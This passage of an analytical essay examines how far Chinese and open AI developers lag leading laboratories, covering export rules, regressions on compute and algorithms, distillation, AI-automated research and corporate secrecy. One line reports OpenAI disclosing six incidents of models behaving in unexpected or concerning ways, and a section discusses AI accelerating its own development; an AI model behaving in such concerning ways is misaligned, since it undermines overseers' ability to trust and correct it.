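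The rule may also change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers some of its legal claims contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought the bill was necessary.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Business Times article that carried the report, adds that Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027. If a flagship model takes a fixed amount of compute, an interval of 12 months or more implies that Moonshot would lose at least half its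 supply.

The effect on the lead could be large. By Raschka's count, Moonshot was 64 days behind the best closed models when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By the time Kimi K4 came out, the lag would have grown to about five months if the release was at the end of January, or ten months if it was on 1 July. Other Chinese developers will probably release something better before July, so ten months is an upper limit for open models as a group.

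The forecast rests on one anonymous person's account of a worst case. Moonshot may get licences, and it is looking for compute in Europe, where the rule also applies. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its Ascend chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. The rule might therefore affect which Chinese laboratory leads more than how far China lags.

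American companies are also tightening their defences against distillation, so the rule's effect will be hard to isolate. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one of Reuters' sources said stronger safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and thought the new rule could push it into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mostly helps with the later training that refines a model, while limits on rented compute affect the large first stage of training that a new flagship needs.

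Earlier chip controls slowed training less than many expected. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Chinese companies kept training strong models but lacked the chips to serve their users. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K2 was slow. Mint thought the shortage helped explain why these companies released weights, since companies elsewhere could then run the models for them. Restricting compute can therefore lead to more open models.

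Even so, Moonshot's case suggests that compute can shorten frontier developers' lead when an experienced laboratory gets enough of it. Most sponsored compute goes in much smaller amounts to much less experienced teams, so it mainly increases the number of people who can build models some years behind the frontier or study models built by others. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026) reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. By comparison, the sample NAIRR grant is worth $100,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

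## Regressions and experiments: shared algorithms, compute and copied outputs

Moonshot's forecast assumes that losing compute means losing time. But developers with more chips usually also have more researchers and better methods, so comparing two companies can't show which advantage produced the lead. Researchers try to separate these causes statistically by comparing hundreds of models. Engineers do it by swapping one method at a time in small training runs.

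### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measure each model by its accuracy $y$ on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They estimate its training compute as $c = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, and fit this equation:

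$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It is 0 for a model that scores 50% and about 1 for a model that scores 73%. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and the other terms are:

- $\beta_c \log_{10} c_i$, the effect of compute. They estimate $\beta_c$ at 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute.
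- $\delta_t$, a fixed effect for time. This is one number for all the models released in the same period, and there are three periods. Mertens and colleagues read it as algorithmic progress that all developers share.
- $\nu_j$, a fixed effect for the developer, with one number for each of ten large companies and for three groups of smaller ones. They call it the "secret sauce".
- $\varepsilon_i$, whatever is left over for the individual model.

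Dividing an effect by $\beta_c$ and raising 10 to the result gives a multiplier on compute, $M = 10^{\delta_t/\beta_c}$. The time effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, which gives $10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$. A developer in the first period, October 2022 to September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score.

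The developer effects are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much out of their compute as the group of small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. The range among the ten large companies is about 27-fold. OpenAI's multiplier is about 10, but its margin of error is so wide that OpenAI may have had no advantage over small developers. The regression is least informative about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are among the companies whose secrets matter most. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for the developer and the period, large developers' models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

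Compute, developer and period are correlated, because large companies use more compute and later models tend to be bigger. The share of the variation in scores attributed to compute therefore depends on whether the analyst adds it to the regression first or last. A Shapley split averages over every possible order. With this method, compute explains 32% of the variation across the 809 models, the developer 14% and the period about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the large companies' models alone, compute explains 45%.

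### Compute at the frontier

Compute matters much more for the best models, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to it. The best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
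| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The components add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size.

The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was far stronger than Llama 2 70B, so the data evidently leave it out. GPT-4.5's compute, about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, is an outside estimate and eight times what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 had used as much compute as Grok 4, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, and the model would look less inefficient for its size. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Compute then contributes 1.5 and shared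 progress 0.7, so compute is still the larger factor, but by a smaller margin.

The 80 to 90% figure also describes improvement over time, while a lead is a difference between two developers at one moment. If a leader and a follower both multiplied their compute by 5,000, compute would explain most of each one's improvement but none of the gap between them. The result implies that a follower can't stay near the frontier without fast-growing compute, but not that 80 to 90% of a lead comes from compute.

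Methods matter more for reaching a fixed capability level with little compute, where the access effect is strongest. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with about $10^{23.1}$ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with $10^{21.4}$, a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

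They repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems and found a larger shared gain, of 11 times. But they left out reasoning models because they lacked data on how much compute those models used to answer, so the study provides little evidence about the period after o1.

### Why the time effect can't identify publication

Suppose one laboratory publishes a method that raises scores as much as 7.5 times the compute would, and every other laboratory adopts it within weeks. If each laboratory had instead found the method in secret, the models would have the same scores and the same compute, so the regression would give $\delta_t$ the same value. The 7.5 therefore measures how much the field improved, but not how much of the improvement came from reading papers.

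The time effect also includes anything else that helped most developers at about the same time, such as staff changing employers, better public datasets, training on ChatGPT's answers, and leaked test questions in training data. Each period lasts nine to twelve months, about as long as many measured leads, so if one company used a method in January 2024 and its rivals copied it by June, the regression would count most of the benefit as shared progress and miss the delay.

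The estimates for single periods look odd too. The shared gain was already 7.8-fold in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and 7.5-fold in the last, which would mean that the field's methods improved greatly in the first year and not at all afterwards. It seems more likely that the time effect partly reflects which models were in the sample.

Many of those models also share a base model. Mertens and colleagues found the amount of training data for 211 base models, which account for 770 entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the source of most of their scores. The rest of those entries are modified versions of the base models. A small firm that fine-tuned a large company's open model therefore appears in the regression with the large company's compute. Part of the difference between developers may reflect how well they use released weights, which is a separate route of diffusion.

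A developer effect also doesn't prove that a company has secrets, because a company can get more from its compute by applying public methods carefully. Mertens and colleagues mention teacher models as one possible ingredient, so part of a company's "secret sauce" may be another company's outputs.

### What it costs to invent a method

Barnett (2025) took a more direct approach in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model, so at least 12 came from others. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work more, so DeepSeek's real share may be smaller. This is good evidence that a follower near the frontier relies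 on published methods, though we can't tell from it how long DeepSeek would have needed to find the other 12 by itself.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute of all the experiments in the original paper. The Transformer experiments took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The A100 part of the sample NAIRR grant would be enough to run them 700 times, or the FlashAttention experiments 45 times. For a quarter of the innovations, such as the ZeRO method used in DeepSpeed, researchers needed hardly any operations, because they could quickly check that the innovation left the result mathematically unchanged. They still needed many chips to test these innovations at scale.

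Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. This fits the regression, since having a good idea takes far less compute than turning it into a frontier model.

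A team with a small sponsored grant can therefore have enough compute to invent a method that others adopt, but the compute needed is rising. Among innovations whose compute use can be measured, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take about $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2028, equal to about 36 of the sample grants.

The totals are lower bounds on what researchers spent, because papers seldom report failed experiments. The totals also leave out the work of checking that a method works in a large model, which may take far more resources than the original experiments. A published method therefore mostly saves followers from searching through ideas that didn't work.

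### Methods that need scale

An ablation experiment measures a component's contribution by removing or replacing it and training the model again. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues used this method to compare Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is the error in predicting the next token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes a larger model. By contrast, the gains from a better optimizer and from replacing a Transformer's older components with modern ones stayed about the same at every size.

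Publishing a method that works better at scale can widen a gap in effective compute. If such a method made a leader 29 times as efficient and a follower 7.9 times as efficient, a tenfold gap would become a 37-fold gap. This example exaggerates the effect, because the models behind the two figures differ in compute by more than a factor of ten, but the gap would still clearly widen. Epoch AI makes the same point about compute-rich laboratories.

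The result also affects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's often-cited estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that draws on the ablation experiments, argues that much of this apparent progress comes from how Epoch AI measures it. According to the essay, developers adopted the Transformer once, but its advantage over LSTMs grew as models got bigger, so Epoch AI's method counts an old invention as new progress every year. The essay estimates that all other improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author acknowledges having no experience of training language models.

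If algorithms improve by only 30% a year, delaying a paper gains the leader less. In the simple lead formula, publishing six months late added 2.9 months to the lead when algorithms improved threefold a year. At 30%, with the same growth in compute, it adds about one month.

A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputes the low figure. It lists methods from published model reports and argues that Muon, a newer optimizer, gives about a twofold gain on its own. It also compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, and finds a more than tenfold gain without distillation or synthetic data. But HellaSwag does not measure loss, and better training text may improve benchmark scores much more than general text prediction.

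Data could be a large part of the disagreement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of compute. OpenAI had spent about $43,000 on GPT-2, nearly 600 times as much. The essay's guess is that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning for particular hardware and 8 from better data. Karpathy used FineWeb-EDU, a public collection of educational web pages, so on this guess an open dataset helped more than published algorithms did.

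The NanoGPT speedrun, a small-scale example of open collaboration, is a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible, with all records made public. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. If that average held throughout, the whole gain took about 5,600 hours of work, which anyone who downloads the code doesn't have to repeat.

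METR (2026) cautions that training a model of 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training one of more than 100 billion. The record also omits ideas that failed. The contest is better evidence that sharing saves work than that it would save as much work in training frontier models.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete by being more efficient. The gap is at least that large for some followers. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

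A laboratory with little compute could try to invent better methods. Scarcity may help, since an untested idea is less risky to try in a small training run, while a company with an enormous run prefers methods it trusts. DeepSeek's memory-saving attention and GRPO are examples of what can result. But experiments also take compute, and the leading laboratories can pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Scaling laws, large Transformer-based language models and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore suspects that laboratories with more compute are more likely to invent new methods.

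Replicating the leaders' methods saves a follower from having to discover them, but Epoch AI doubts that the saving is anywhere near tenfold. Leaders also read their followers' papers, and researchers move between the two groups in both directions. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Market value is a poor proxy for model quality, so this is only weak evidence that rivals' knowledge helps a company but doesn't replace its own resources.

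Training on a stronger model's outputs favours followers more clearly, since the developer with the strongest model has no better model to copy. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

By the simple lead formula, a tenfold gap means a lead of 12 months when effective compute grows tenfold a year. Most measured leads in 2026 are shorter. A lead of eight months would mean that followers make up a factor of about 2.2 through efficiency, and a lead of four months a factor of 4.6. These factors are compatible with Epoch AI's guess about copied outputs, but papers, free software or more careful engineering would produce the same numbers. A tenfold gap in total spending also may not be a tenfold gap in training compute.

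### Distilling R1 into smaller models

Strictly, distillation means training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next token. A company that buys access to a rival's model usually sees only the text it generates, and most people now call training on that text distillation too.

DeepSeek provided a useful test when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. It used about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4 billion tokens, compared with trillions in a large pretraining run. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the table lists 37 billion.

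| Model | Parameters in use (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but does little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A follower that copies outputs can therefore look nearly level on one test and far behind on another.

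The 32-billion-parameter model also allows a comparison between copying outputs and using the method. DeepSeek reached 47% on AIME by applying reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size, and ByteDance later reached 50%. Training on R1's outputs gave 72.6%. For small teams, then, R1's outputs were much more useful than its training method alone, at least on these mathematics problems. But DeepSeek first had to train R1, partly with reinforcement learning.

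Broader tests suggest smaller savings from distillation. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's cheaper "mini" models seem nearly as good as its main ones in ordinary use. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. But mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks. Such tuning could be one reason open models look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones.

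### Anthropic's accusations

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have had 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

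The accusation describes what the companies collected but not how much it improved their models. There is little independent evidence. Some analysts compare how often models overuse particular words, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from learning from OpenAI's models to learning from Google's Gemini. Similar evidence suggests that Anthropic's own models may have learned from DeepSeek's, which could be true or could mean the technique is unreliable.

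If the accusations are right, they weaken the case that published methods and free software explain how quickly the three companies caught up. The companies could also have combined copied outputs with both. But distillation can't take a follower far beyond the model it copies, and a leader can withhold its best model or, as OpenAI did with o1, hide the model's reasoning. A follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

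### AI-run research and gains that leaders keep

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. A company could use a strong internal model to find better algorithms and keep both private. Its lead might then grow no matter how much others share.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, gives the log-perplexity (the same quantity as loss) of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. On (geometric) average, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

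*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take one year at the later rate.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump has an ordinary explanation, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of human research and delayed growth in compute arrived together. The blogger thezvi likewise observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity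 As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The sevenfold figure therefore partly reflects how slow the earlier period was.

Loss also misses much of what companies do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss barely moved in the years when o1 appeared and DeepSeek caught up with it, so the curve would have shown neither event.

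Still, a gap in loss can be converted into months of progress. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's sample, with permission, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 0.059 worse than the model with a loss of 0.76. The gap is about four and a half months at the rate of progress since February, and would have been 32 months at the earlier rate. OpenAI acknowledges that publishing such numbers lets competitors see how far behind they are, but competitors can't learn how to catch up from the numbers alone.

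Evidence from inside Anthropic points more strongly towards automation. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Such a conclusion is difficult to check. METR (2026) had noted in July that anyone crediting progress to AI must also estimate how much human research and training compute contributed.

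Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, the company did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. So Anthropic believes it has knowledge worth keeping from rivals, or at least has an interest in acting as if it does. The redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how much of that knowledge concerns algorithms.

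Other measurements suggest that AI still contributes unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. METR gave agents up to $10,000 per attempt to improve the NanoGPT speedrun record, which people had refined for almost two years. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. Gains are hard to find in that contest, and stronger models have come out since.

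Followers can use the same kind of AI help, but they pay more for it and can buy only what the leaders choose to sell. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a team of 25, the size of GPT-3's core team, would spend about $15 million a year, while OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models.

If only the leaders are speeding up, their lead should be growing. When a leader moves twice as fast as a follower, each month adds a month to the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. From October 2025 to November 2026, that would have added about a year to the lag. Raschka's count shows no such growth. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November. Followers may also have sped up, through coding agents, copied outputs or published methods. But thezvi points out that the doubling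 is clear only when METR counts Anthropic's unreleased models, which Raschka's comparison leaves out. The leaders' private lead may have grown while their public lead did not.

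## Expert estimates: what secrecy and delay are worth

Some people who train these models, study the companies or protect their systems have estimated how much a company's secrets are worth. That can't be determined from regressions or from Anthropic's redactions.

### Papers that OpenAI and DeepMind held back

Cottier estimated how long OpenAI and DeepMind delayed their papers. He took the time between the end of training and publication, and subtracted three months for testing the model and writing the paper. He guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published, which gives a delay of four months. His dates for Gopher were better, because DeepMind's paper gives them. DeepMind trained the model in November and December 2020 and published a year later, a delay of nine months.

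The three-month allowance comes from Cottier's intuition. Meta needed four months for the same work on OPT-175B, and a four-month allowance would make the delays three months and eight months. The GPT-3 figure also depends on a guessed date and could easily be wrong by half, but DeepMind clearly waited much longer than it had to.

OpenAI and DeepMind both seem to have waited partly out of caution. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that delaying the paper was one thing the company could do about the risks of very advanced AI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The employee described the wait as tense, because another group could have published first. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind kept Gopher's code, data and weights to itself to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier supposes that DeepMind delayed publication for the same reason.

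Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed other developers, though he doesn't say by how many months. The GPT-3 delay lasted four months but probably slowed them by less than that. In January 2020, about when the GPT-3 paper could have been ready, OpenAI published its scaling laws, which showed that a language model's loss falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. Cottier calls this arguably the key insight behind GPT-3. Rivals could read about the idea during the delay, and lacked only the demonstration that it worked at GPT-3's size.

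Keeping the result secret permanently would probably not have gained OpenAI much more, since Cottier thinks another developer would have found it in about six months.

### From delay to silence

OpenAI went further with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size or architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the data or the training method. It attributes the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become a more important reason as models grew more capable. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he also told The Verge that OpenAI had been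 "wrong" to share its research so openly.

Sutskever's explanation shows that OpenAI expected the details to help its rivals, but not how much. A company loses little by staying silent, so it would make sense to withhold the details even if they would save rivals only a few weeks.

Early in 2023, Google decided that its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had used the findings in its products, according to Fox Business, which cites the Washington Post. One reason was a worry that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

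Two years later the Financial Times reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises that report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI and quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also blocks some papers altogether, including ones that compare its Gemini models unfavourably with a competitor's. Blocking those comparisons protects the company's reputation but not its technical lead.

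The report relies on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Scientists need publications for their careers, so they have some reason to dislike the rules, but the details are specific and came from several people. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, objected that DeepMind would be unlikely to release something like AlphaFold as readily under such rules.

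In the simple lead formula, a six-month delay adds one to three months to a lead, depending on how fast algorithms improve. Six months is longer than the average four-month lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026. If Google releases a model on the day it embargoes the paper behind it, open developers will on average match the model two months before they can read the paper. They evidently get what they need in other ways, though the paper might speed them up.

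### What laboratories disclose in 2026

Disclosure has declined since then by most measures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least. The fall is partly due to changes in the index, which added questions in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models are now the least transparent.

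Developers that release model weights can disclose as little about their methods as those that don't. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that Meta published no technical report for its open-weight model Llama 4. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late. AI21 Labs went against the trend, rising from second-to-last place in the index in 2023 to first in 2025.

The leading companies have instead begun to publish more about speed and safety. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Like OpenAI's loss figures, these disclosures contain no methods that a rival could copy.

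Secrecy about methods can also hinder outside safety checks, because the information a company calls a trade secret is often what outsiders need to judge a model's risks. In October 2026 RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what independent evaluators publish because they feared evaluators might pass technology to competitors. The ideas under discussion included having staff supervise evaluators and barring evaluators from working for several laboratories at once. Anthropic says it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports, but that evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI says it usually only removes confidential information. In one case it also changed a report's structure, tone and emphasis, although the researchers said their main conclusions remained.

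### Why ideas leak more easily than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines what it would take to keep methods secret. It draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 specialists and interviews with eight experts. Most of the 20 worked in security, and only one was an expert in AI research. The group was therefore well placed to judge how secrets escape but less so to judge what they are worth, which the study doesn't try to estimate.

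A company can keep a model's weights, which are one large file, on a few guarded servers. A method is spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who works with it. A useful trick may fit into a few sentences, so someone can pass it on in conversation without meaning to. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to take out of the company.

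Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism central to the transformer, for example, is one of the most valuable ideas in the field and can be explained briefly. They observe that outsiders can detect some methods, such as the general idea of a reasoning model, from a finished product, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace. Some methods give an advantage for only weeks before others find them, while others might give one for years.

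Unlike stolen weights, a method is useful only to a team with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But such a team can use it in every model it trains afterwards, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable than any single model.

They warn that leaks could save an adversary years of progress. They rely mainly on the eight-month halving estimate, which covers the whole field, including published methods. Stealing the leader's private methods would save years only if those methods were years ahead of public ones. The measured lags of three to ten months suggest that private methods are not that far ahead, at least for the models companies have released.

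### What protection costs

The study describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable adversary. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, which many AI companies may already follow. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at the third level, where a company formally classifies its research, divides staff into groups that each know only part of it, and bans the use of personal devices for research.

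The top two security levels are meant to defend against capable states. Researchers would work in isolated, shielded buildings, and the company would restrict their travel and remote work. At the highest level, some might live on site. A company would need years to prepare, and probably a government's help. The rules would also keep research areas apart, which is especially awkward for AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several of them.

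The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the higher ones. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced physical protection was worth its price, while those from intelligence work mostly thought it essential against states. Hardly anyone denied that strict rules would be expensive or that weak ones would leave secrets exposed, but the experts disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

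Strict secrecy rules could also shorten the lead they are meant to protect. If they slow a leader's algorithmic progress from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, the leader loses a factor of 1.2 every year. That is about one month of lead if the follower's effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the rules also permanently set rivals back by three months, the slowdown cancels that benefit after about three years. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much secrecy slows research.

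### Redwood's two and a half months

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck and Anders, published by the safety organisation Redwood Research in May 2026, estimates the value of inside knowledge. Buck, who wrote the first draft, would value a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, as much as a crystal ball that revealed everything Buck will know about two and a half months from now. The company employees Buck had asked gave similar answers.

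Of the three kinds of knowledge in the estimate, Buck considers private knowledge of safety work the most important, since companies reveal little about how they shape their models' character or handle signs of misbehaviour. Early knowledge of new models comes second. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten months, counting from the earliest date the project, then called Q*, is known to have existed. Companies now release models sooner because competition is stronger. Even when Anthropic restricted Mythos, it published test results a month after its own staff started using the model.

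Algorithms come last. Buck doubts that companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Buck acknowledges in a footnote that many of these models probably learned from closed models' outputs, which would make the gap in methods larger than the gap in performance suggests.

The essay still lists a few algorithmic secrets that mattered. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the scaling rules that DeepMind later published with Chinchilla. OpenAI was also secretive about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, though Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about it.

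The two and a half months are Buck's estimate of how much inside information would help with making AI safe, not of how much longer a leader stays ahead by keeping quiet. A rival who wants to train a better model would value the algorithms far more. Buck also talks to company researchers constantly and hears rumours, so the information would be worth more to a developer without those contacts. But a rival laboratory that has already found the same methods would gain almost nothing.

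Readers of *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* disagreed about how much secret algorithms matter. One had the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets, but could not reconcile this with open models being so close behind. This reader suggested that copied outputs might explain more than Buck allowed, that open models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. Another agreed with Buck that the companies had few valuable secrets and credited the closed companies' advantage mainly to compute. A third pointed out that researchers learn less from reading a laboratory's results than from running experiments there.

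### Whether ideas spread anyway

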